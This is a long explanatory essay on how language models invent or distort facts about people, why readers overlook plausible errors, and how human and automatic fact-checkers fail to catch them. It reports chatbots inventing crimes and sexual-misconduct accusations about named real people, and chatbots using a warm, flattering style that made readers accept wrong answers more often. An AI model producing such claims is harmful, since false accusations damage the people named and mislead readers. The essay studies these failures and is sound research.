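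Long conversations also remain difficult for language models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test called HalluHard, in which a simulated user asks two follow-up questions after each initial question. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. The questions covered law, research, medicine and programming, so the results are not direct evidence about biographies.

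### Invented crimes

Some of the most damaging errors do not fit the contrast between famous and obscure people. A model can invent a whole episode in the life of someone it has plainly learned a lot about.

In October 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google to complain about an answer from one of its Gemma models. Asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model made up an allegation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 state senate campaign. Blackburn did run for the state senate, but in 1998. The setting therefore fits her career, even though the central event is invented.

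The Washington Post reported a similar case in 2023. A colleague of Jonathan Turley, a well-known legal commentator, had asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by American law professors, and it named Turley. It placed the made-up incident at Georgetown University and cited a Post article that does not exist. Turley teaches at George Washington University, in the same city. The wrong university is a plausible error that fits his profile, but it appears within an entirely invented story.

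Both questions asked for a scandal. As with the made-up subjects in PhantomBench, the wording may have led the model to supply one, and what it had learned about the person then made the story more specific. These cases became news because the accusations were serious, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

Language models can also mix true and false details about private people. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, its answer was that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but the answer included the correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

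ChatGPT may have got these personal details right because its training data included some text about Holmen. Without any, it would probably have got them wrong, as it did with Brenda Johnston's birthplace. At least the town could also have been a lucky guess, because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a likely choice for someone with a Norwegian name. Either way, a few correct personal details are not good evidence that the rest of a biography is true, even when the person is so obscure that the training data contains little about them.

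## Why do readers overlook plausible errors?

Someone may know that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu and still not notice the error in a sentence that gives his birthplace as Chicago. Psychologists have studied this kind of oversight since 1981. In their standard example, a researcher asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. People fail to notice the wrong name because it closely resembles the right one.

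### Why people miss the wrong name

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, review the research on the Moses illusion. In the original experiment, by Erickson and Mattson, people answered 52% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, even though they knew the right names and the researchers had warned them that some questions might be unanswerable. When the question named Nixon instead of Moses, the illusion disappeared.

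Lack of knowledge explains very little of why readers overlook plausible errors. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, cite an experiment in which Speckmann and Unkelbach also tested whether people knew the correct facts. Excluding questions where people didn't know the facts lowered the rate of oversights only from 54% to 52%.

People usually seem to miss the mistake, rather than notice it and answer anyway out of politeness. Reder and Kusbit told some people to reject distorted questions and others to overlook small mistakes. If people normally notice the mistake and then choose to ignore it, rejecting the question should be easier because it takes one step fewer, but it was harder. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students multiple-choice questions that always included "can't say" as an option, and the students still fell for 49% of the distorted ones.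 In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

Partial matching is the best-supported explanation. Readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it once enough of it fits. The animals, the pairs and the Ark all match the story of Noah, and Moses is another Old Testament figure who took orders from God. Readers look more closely only when the fit is poor, as it is with Nixon. This shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm, because most sentences people read contain no planted errors.

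### Strong and weak impostors

If partial matching is right, people should notice a wrong name more often when it is less similar to the right one. Beucler and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by giving 200 Americans 20 trivia questions each, half of them distorted. One group saw strong impostors, such as Moses for Noah or Sylvester Stallone for Arnold Schwarzenegger. The other saw weaker ones, such as Goliath for Noah or Johnny Depp for Schwarzenegger.

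Everyone answered half the questions while remembering a pattern of crosses, with five seconds for each question, and the other half with no time limit. The table shows how often they recognised that a distorted question was faulty.

| | Strong impostor | Weak impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds, with a pattern to remember | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| Unlimited time | 30.1% | 47.2% |

People caught more errors when the impostor was less similar to the original and when they had more time. But even with a weak impostor and unlimited time, they missed more than half of the faulty questions. They answered 86% of the undistorted questions correctly even under time pressure, so they were not just guessing.

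People seemed to partly notice the mismatch. Under time pressure, they were about 74% confident when they missed the error in a distorted question, compared with 89% when they correctly answered a normal one. Readers who miss an error may therefore feel slightly less sure than usual without knowing why, though 74% is still high.

Many language model errors resemble strong impostors, which are wrong details closely related to the correct ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 245 false answers that models gave to Japanese questions. Many of them replaced a name with another of the same type, such as Shinzo Abe with another former prime minister of Japan. Chicago is a similar error in a claim about Obama, because it is an American city with a real connection to him. Readers would probably notice a weak impostor, such as Paris, more often.

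A shared surname can have the same effect as a shared background. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* used questions such as what famous line Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted these questions, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. They missed the wrong Armstrong about as often as they missed Moses, and missed names that combined both kinds of resemblance even more often. Readers may therefore also be prone to miss the error when a model confuses two people with the same surname, as GPT-2 XL seemed to do with the invented Nina Schopenhauer.

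### The text around the error

People catch a wrong detail more often when their attention is on it. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson put the wrong name at the start of a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether it was true. People missed the error 26.5% of the time, about half as often as in the first experiment. The second experiment changed both the position of the name and the task, so either change could explain the improvement.

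The same error could be easier to catch in a short answer than in a long one. Someone who asks a chatbot where Obama was born will look straight at the city, but in a biography, the birthplace may be a passing detail in a sentence about his career.

True details may also make a false one beside them more believable. If readers accept a passage once enough of it fits, each true detail brings the passage closer to being accepted. In support of this, Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a finding that the illusion is stronger when a distorted question shares more words with the correct version. In Min and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's biographies of the most frequently mentioned people had about four supported claims for every unsupported one, which gives a reader many details that fit.

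A longer text, however, gives readers more chances to notice a mistake, and one obvious mistake may make them doubt the rest. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people tend to overestimate the reliability of longer answers, even when these are less accurate. This finding is consistent with true details making false ones more believable, but people may simply take length as a sign of effort. A proper test would put the same error in biographies with different numbers of true details, which none of these studies did.

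### Expertise, easy reading and vigilance

Experts are better at noticing errors in their own field, but they still miss some. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history to look out for errors while answering questions in both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own subject, but they still missed some even when the errors were bold and underlined. They are unlikely to have skipped those words, so reading a wrong word carefully does not guarantee that a person will compare it with what they know.

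Scientists also overlook some errors in answers about their own papers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had ten scientists write questions about papers they had written and judge a model's answers. Without guidance, all ten noticed where the model had misunderstood a paper. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as wrong authors or journals, and only because the scientist's own name was wrong. With a checklist, eight found such details according to the paper's table, although its text lists only five. The scientists could recognise at least some of these errors but had not been looking for them.

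Readers also overlook more errors when a text is easy to read. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed the Moses question in either a clear black font or a hard-to-read grey script. Of the students who saw the clear font, 15 of 17 answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 who saw the grey script. A second experiment, with 60 students and a question that confused Joshua with Jonah, found a similar difference, with 47% for the easier font and 23% for the harder one.

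But students who read hard print did worse on an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, the share who answered "Switzerland" fell from 88% to 53%. The fall in the second was too small to rule out chance. Song and Schwarz conclude that people trust their first thought less when reading takes effort, which helps only when that thought is wrong. The samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

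Chatbots write clearly about famous and obscure people alike, so ease of reading should make both kinds of error harder to notice. Song and Schwarz describe earlier work in which people were more likely to judge statements such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" true when the colours made the text easy to read. Few of those readers can have known the answer. Readers could believe a smoothly written, invented biography of Brenda Johnston for the same reason. Errors about a famous person might be even harder to notice, because familiar material is easier to process and people tend to examine it less closely.

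People are also better at catching errors when errors are more common, as Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* by varying how many questions were distorted. A chatbot that is usually right about famous people may therefore make its readers less watchful. It makes far more errors about obscure people, but those errors can make readers more watchful only if readers notice some of them.

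Missed errors can also stay in memory. Bottoms and colleagues found that people who overlooked an error were more likely to repeat it later when answering a general knowledge question, even if they had known the right fact beforehand. For example, someone who doesn't notice the error in a sentence that says Obama was born in Chicago may later give Chicago as his birthplace.

### Fabricated chatbot answers

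The Moses experiments hid errors in questions, whereas Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested how well people notice errors in a chatbot's answers. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions from TruthfulQA: a true one, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. In one example, the correct answer was the colour white. The minor fabrication changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the major one changed it to neon green and described this as a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

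Each of 419 Americans rated 18 answers, six of each type, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The researchers counted a fabrication as detected if it was rated 1 or 2, so someone choosing ratings at random would detect 40% of fabrications.

| | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
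|---|---|---|
| Average rating without a warning | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average rating with a warning | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Detected without a warning | 25% | 48% |
| Detected with a warning | 32% | 57% |

Without a warning, people detected only a quarter of the minor fabrications. They did worse than if they had rated the answers at random, because they were inclined to believe what they read. The warning helped a little with both kinds of fabrication and did not make people more suspicious of true answers, which they rated at about 4.0 with or without it.

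The experiment does not show that readers catch invented lives more easily than wrong details about famous people. None of the answers was a biography, so "minor" and "major" do not correspond to those two kinds of error. The researchers had asked the model for minor fabrications that were hard to spot and major ones that were noticeable, so the difference in detection partly confirms that the model followed instructions. The major fabrications also contradicted things most people know, whereas nothing in the invented life of Brenda Johnston, the salmon biologist, would strike a reader as odd.

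Nahar and colleagues also chose not to ask whether people already knew the answers, because asking might have made them more careful. Their results therefore don't separate people who overlooked an error they could have recognised from people who could not have recognised it.

In a follow-up experiment with 560 people, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Catch Me if You Search*) tested whether search results help readers notice errors in answers written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw three Google results beside each answer, another ran their own searches, and a third saw only the answer. About nine in ten of the results contained a correct answer.

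| Average accuracy rating | True answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results shown with the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| People searched for themselves | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of both major and minor fabrications, but the average rating for minor ones stayed above 3, the middle of the scale. People were also less sure when judging minor fabrications than major ones. Those who said they enjoy thinking hard gave major fabrications lower ratings than others did, but they were no better at spotting minor ones.

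Without search results, both kinds of fabrication were more believable than in the first experiment. The newer models may have written better fakes, but the instructions to the models and the participants also differed. The models in both experiments are now old, and neither experiment shows how readers would respond to errors that a current chatbot makes on its own.

### Do readers check?

A reader who doesn't recognise an error can still look the fact up. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, and most said they check its answers at least some of the time. But when researchers watch people use chatbots, they often see little checking. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used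 ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked on only about 12% of them. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers, though a group this small can only suggest a pattern.

An answer may not have to look suspicious before people check it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them. People could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

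If that holds for biographies, the people who never check will miss both kinds of error unless they already know the facts. But all the wrong answers in this experiment were plausible. When the right answer was Suriname, for example, the chatbot named neighbouring French Guiana. A plainly odd answer might have led more people to check.

People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and friendly, using emojis and praising the question. People who consulted another AI system tended to answer more accurately, but those who used ordinary web search did not.

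Labels that show how confident the model is might help readers decide what to check. Warren and colleagues tested several kinds of label, including percentages, in an experiment with 5,151 people. The labels slightly changed how accurate an answer seemed, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In interviews with eight users, one took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer.

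That reading would be risky for errors like Chicago. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, the probability a model gave to its answer could not be used to tell associated errors from correct answers. A label based on that probability would look much the same for both, and might discourage a reader from looking up a wrong detail.

### What readers know about the person

Readers know more about famous people, so they are better equipped to catch errors about them. Many people could correct Obama's birthplace from memory, but hardly anyone could correct Brenda Johnston's. This is a serious objection to the idea that plausible errors about famous people are harder to catch. The Moses experiments do not resolve it, because they compare strong and weak impostors in stories people know. They suggest that readers will miss a false birthplace of Chicago for Obama more often than one of Paris, but they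 do not test whether readers will miss Chicago more often than an invented detail about a stranger.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made that comparison with biographies. A simple formula shows what the result would depend on. Let k be the share of readers who know the right fact, d the chance that one of them notices the error, and s the chance that a reader who does not know the fact suspects the answer anyway. The share of readers who catch the error is then

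k × d + (1 − k) × s

This example uses made-up numbers, with d set at 30%, close to the rate at which people caught strong impostors when they had unlimited time.

| Wrong detail | Readers who know the fact (k) | Suspicion among the rest (s) | Readers who catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama's birthplace | 70% | 5% | 23% |
| The title of Angela Merkel's doctoral thesis | 1% | 5% | 5% |
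| Brenda Johnston's birthplace | 0% | 10% | 10% |

With these numbers, readers catch the error about Obama most often and the one about Merkel least often. A person's fame helps readers catch an error only if they know the particular fact, and most people know few facts about even the most famous people. But they may know enough to find a wrong answer convincing. A reader who knows that Andrej Karpathy works on deep learning, but not which papers he wrote, has good reason to believe Claude's mistaken claim that he wrote a famous deep learning paper.

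The example assumes that readers are twice as suspicious of a claim about a stranger, which may not be true. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 71% of participants gave unverifiable claims as a reason for judging an answer to be made up, so readers might doubt a biography of someone they have never heard of. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that, among users who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a flaw that a well-written invention would not have.

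The value of d is also uncertain. Half of the questions in Beucler and colleagues' experiment were faulty, which probably made people more alert than they would be with a mostly accurate chatbot. But a user who asks for a birthplace will pay more attention to it than people pay to an incidental name in a trivia question.

Most users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on subjects they knew. The experiments with experts show that knowledge does help, but people can report only the errors they noticed, so someone who has missed a dozen may sincerely say that they always spot them.

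Some readers of an obscure person's biography know the person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself and knew at once that its story was false. An employer who had never met him would have had nothing to compare it with. A neighbour who knew only his home town and how many sons he had would have found both correct, and might have believed the rest.

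## What can a fact-checker with sources do about each kind?

Looking things up can catch errors that a reader's memory and the model's own signals miss. A fact-checker splits a text into single claims, chooses which to check, searches for sources and judges whether they support each claim. When a wrong detail about a famous person survives this process, the most likely reason is that nobody chose to check it, whereas an invented biography is more likely to survive because the search finds nothing that could refute it.

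### Splitting a text into claims

Most automatic checkers follow FActScore, which Min and colleagues developed for biographies. It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

If A is the list of atomic facts in a biography and C is a source such as Wikipedia, then

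score = (number of facts in A that C supports) ÷ (number of facts in A)

A model's FActScore is the average score of its biographies, leaving out the people it declined to write about.

The sentence "Barack Obama, the 44th US president, was born in Chicago in 1961" contains three atomic facts: his presidency, his birthplace and his birth year. Wikipedia supports two of them, so the sentence scores 2/3. The invented biography of Brenda Johnston, the salmon biologist, contains about ten facts, from her birth in Portland to her award from the American Fisheries Society. Wikipedia supports none of them, so the biography scores 0.

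In the original study, freelancers corrected a program's list of facts from each biography, and others labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true. For each of the three systems they tested, the best automatic version came within 2 percentage points of the human score. However, wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in that overall score. When ChatGPT judged individual facts, most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones.

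Some errors escape at this first step, because the later steps cannot catch an error in a claim that was never extracted. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) tested software that extracts claims from Google's AI-written search summaries. The software left out at least one fact in 62 of 100 samples.

### Choosing which claims to check

FActScore checks every claim, but professional fact-checkers have to choose which claims to check. According to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, and similar outlets monitor news media, politics and social media, and favour claims that could harm people's lives or that users have flagged as possible misinformation. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites research that adds other criteria, including whether evidence is available and whether the claim has spread widely.

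*Fact-check?* also examined 118,112 claims that 39 fact-checking organisations had reviewed, and found that only 8% of the verdicts were "true". This suggests that fact-checkers mostly pick claims that already look doubtful, and plausible errors don't look doubtful.

Software that selects claims to check follows similar rules. *MultiCW* (2026), a dataset for training such software, treats a claim as not worth checking if it is trivial or would do little harm if false. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) uses a category called "unimportant factual statement", which would usually include a wrong birthplace or university. Obama's birthplace is an exception because a conspiracy theory that he was born outside the United States made it a political issue.

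An invented biography of an unknown person is no more likely to attract attention than a plausible error about a famous one. A false accusation would meet the test of harm, but a chatbot's answer reaches only one user unless that user shares it. Professional fact-checkers will therefore rarely see either kind of error, so users and software are left to do most of the checking.

### When sources can refute the claim

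A fact-checker with sources can easily refute the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, because a person has only one birthplace. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models typically judged political claims accurately when they had relevant evidence.

Min and colleagues found similar errors when they examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The system wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. It also called the baseball player Eric Hacker his league's pitcher of the year, when he had been pitcher of the week. In 13 of the 30 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim.

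Another seven cases required reading a whole page and noticing that something was missing. PerplexityAI listed "Cleopatra" among the films of the actress Julia Faye, but her Wikipedia page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her. An actress can appear in any number of films, so a page that names some of them does not rule out others. A wrong birthplace is easy to refute when the person is famous, but fame helps less with a wrong film, award or friendship.

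Pages about a famous person may also mention the wrong answer. A search for Obama and Chicago returns plenty of text about his career there, which a careless checker could take as support for the error. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that a model with 1 billion parameters made this kind of mistake, accepting some claims because their wording resembled the source's. Larger models may be less prone to it.

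Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested a 9-billion-parameter model on claims about the contents of Wikipedia. Human annotators had labelled 65 of these claims "not enough information". The table shows how often the system built on this model gave them the same verdict, depending on which passages it could search.

| Passages available | Correct "not enough information" verdicts |
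|---|---|
| A small set with nothing about the claim's subject | 38 of 39 |
| A small set with passages about the subject | 11 of 26 |
| All of Wikipedia | 14 of 65 |

The system almost always reported a lack of evidence when it had no passages about the subject. When it had passages about the subject that did not settle the claim, it usually gave a definite verdict. Some of those verdicts may be right, since Wikipedia could contain evidence the annotators missed. Still, the result suggests that plentiful material about a famous person can make a checker overconfident about a detail the material does not cover.

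The system also made the opposite mistake. It left undecided 33 of the 215 claims that annotators had labelled as supported or refuted, even though the model had the complete evidence. For example, the model did not label the claim that a film was a horror film as refuted when the page described it as science fiction.

Small deviations can get past a checker too. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease and had a smaller model check each claim against European medical guidelines. A doctor then reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found that five were wrong. All five were near misses, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of 170, and none was a fabrication.

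This does not show that near misses are harder to catch than fabrications. Most of the errors the checker caught were also near misses, and only 6 of 59 were fabrications. If a tenth of the missed errors were fabrications too, a sample of five would contain none about 59% of the time.

### When there is nothing to find

A search for Brenda Johnston the salmon biologist would probably neither support nor refute her biography. FActScore labels a claim "not supported" whether Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Other checkers separate the two cases, which makes the task harder. *ElementCheck* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the possible verdicts) of about 0.72 with two verdicts and 0.53 with three. Guessing would score 0.50 and 0.33.

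Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, checked encyclopedia articles that GPT-5 mini had written from memory. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%, so unsettled claims outnumbered refuted ones by about 25 to 1. Many of these subjects were probably not famous, but the result shows that an article about someone is often not enough to refute a false claim about them.

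Another 43% of the subjects had no Wikipedia article. The researchers searched 133 selected websites for evidence about them, and where they found usable evidence, it supported 57.6% of the claims.

Checkers also follow different rules when evidence is missing. Saeed and Razniewski label claims without enough evidence "insufficient". *ClaimCheck* (2025) instructs the model to treat a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it, although it also allows "not enough evidence" as a last resort. *PolitNuggets* (2026), which checks facts about politicians, instructs the model to choose "likely true" when the evidence is thin or ambiguous. If a search found only a passing mention of a Brenda Johnston in Oregon, these rules could lead to three different verdicts on her biography.

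None of these rules suits every claim, because a failed search is more informative about some claims than others. Let π be the chance that a claim is true before the search, and q the chance that the search would find support if it were true. If a search never finds support for a false claim, the chance that the claim is true after a failed search is

π(1 − q) ÷ (1 − πq)

The values in this example are made up. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons. Such a crime would almost certainly have made the news, so q might be 0.95. If the claim had a 50% chance of being true before the search, a failed search cuts that to about 5%. A private person's birthplace rarely appears in public sources, so q might be 0.1, and a failed search cuts the chance only from 50% to about 47%.

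The result also depends on where the checker looks. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked biographies by a small Llama model against web search results and against the person's Wikipedia article. Web search supported an average of 35% of the claims in a biography, while the Wikipedia article supported only 14%. Because the claims were the same, the gap reflects what the article leaves out and any evidence in it that the checker failed to retrieve.

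For most people's private lives, the only good sources are personal ones. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* checked 366 scenes in a model-written autobiography of a real person. It verified 12 and found 19 that the record contradicted, but 114 had no independent source. The sources that did exist were mostly the person's own memoirs and collected anecdotes. Someone checking a stranger's biography would rarely have records like these.

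Models sometimes give a definite verdict even when the relevant evidence is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the relevant evidence for 300 claims with passages about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a definite verdict on 43 of them. Across the four systems in this test, between 63% and 81% of the definite verdicts were correct, perhaps because the models had learned the facts in training. They would not have such knowledge about an unknown person.

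### How often automatic checkers are wrong

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared their checker of the same name with earlier ones. The table shows how often each checker accepted claims in a set of long answers that human annotators had labelled unsupported. It also shows the average number of searches per answer across this set and a second one.

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Searches per answer |
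|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 61% | 0 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| FIRE | 48% | 38 |
| FActScore | 47% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42% | 0 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer | 36% | 3 |

Even the best checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. SAFE searched the most and had the worst result, so more searching did not reliably help. The figures for FActScore and FIRE are less certain because the claims those two checkers extracted often did not match the annotators' list.

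Amatya and colleagues got a much more favourable result for VeriScore. Two of them independently judged 300 claims using the evidence available to the checkers. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. In this test, VeriScore seldom accepted an unsupported claim but often rejected a supported one.

The difference may come partly from the evidence. Amatya and colleagues judged claims only from the search results and Wikipedia passages they had, so their audit could reveal a misreading but not a misleading source. The type of error may matter too. Most of their claims came from biographies written by a small model, and about two-thirds of what it wrote was unsupported. A claim that resembles nothing in the sources may be easier to reject than one that is almost right. Neither study sorted the errors in a way that could test this.

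The cardiology checker also rejected many correct claims. Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 of its rejections and found that only 284, or 47%, were real errors. In another 235 cases, the claim agreed with the guidelines. Each run caught only 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors, though three runs combined caught 71% to 80%.

If the system rewrites a claim that was wrongly rejected, it can introduce a new error. In the same study, the correction process introduced 35% of the real errors left in the final answers. The system still reduced errors overall, and only 1.7% of its final answers contained an error that it had flagged but not fixed.

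### True claims about the wrong person

A fact-checker who checks a biography claim by claim assumes that it is true if every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that this assumption can fail when several people share a name.

Researchers collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave language models five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football. FActScore gave the biography 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim about some Dick Hanley, even though no one person fits them all.

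Chiang and Lee therefore changed the method. Their version groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the real person who best matches each group, and checks the whole group against that person's page alone. Human annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | Score after grouping claims by person |
|---|---|---|
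| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower after claims were grouped by person. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, so more of its claims were true of someone, but it was worse at distinguishing people who shared a name. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

These are old models, and the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous names. But the same problem could arise when checking an invented biography. If a program searches for each claim about Brenda Johnston separately, it may find one woman of that name who was born in Portland and another who studied at the University of Oregon. It could then mark both claims as supported, even though no single Brenda Johnston fits the biography.

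A text can also score well with little information about the person. Amatya and colleagues describe a model that wrote that it had no information about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, then added that garden designers consider climate and soil. The checker accepted the claims about garden designers because they are true, although they reveal nothing about Suarez. For each method that produced long answers, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained true but irrelevant claims.

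### How many errors get through?

A simple formula combines the reader's suspicion with the checker's chance of success. Suppose a share p of the claims in a text is wrong, a reader suspects each error with chance s, and a check refutes a suspected error with chance r. The share of all claims that are wrong and go uncaught is

p(1 − s·r)

and the share of errors that go uncaught is 1 − s·r. The values of p, s and r in this table are invented.

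| | Famous person | Obscure person |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are wrong (p) | 5% | 60% |
| Chance that a reader suspects an error (s) | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that a check refutes it (r) | 95% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors as a share of all claims | 4.5% | 51% |
| Uncaught errors as a share of all errors | 90.5% | 85% |

With these values, the obscure person's biography leaves the reader with about 11 times as many false claims as the famous person's, but each error about the famous person is slightly more likely to go uncaught. Which kind of error is harder to catch therefore depends on whether one counts the errors left in a text or considers the chance of missing each one.

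The two biographies also need different remedies. If the reader checked every claim (s = 100%), uncaught errors would fall to 0.25% of all claims about the famous person, but only to 42% for the obscure one. Checking more claims helps much less when sources cannot refute the errors.

For an obscure person, it helps more to reject claims that have no support, even if no source refutes them. If this raised the chance of rejecting a suspected error from 30% to 90%, and the reader checked every claim, uncaught errors would fall to 6% of all claims. But the reader would also reject true claims that nobody has documented.

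The comparison between 90.5% and 85% is sensitive to the assumed rates. If readers suspected 20% of the errors about the famous person instead of 10%, only 81% would go uncaught, fewer than for the obscure person. The 95% chance of refutation is optimistic for details such as films and awards, which a fact-checker often cannot rule out from sources. The formula also assumes that s and r are the same for every error in a biography. If the errors that look oddest are easier to refute, as they may be, readers would catch more than the formula predicts.
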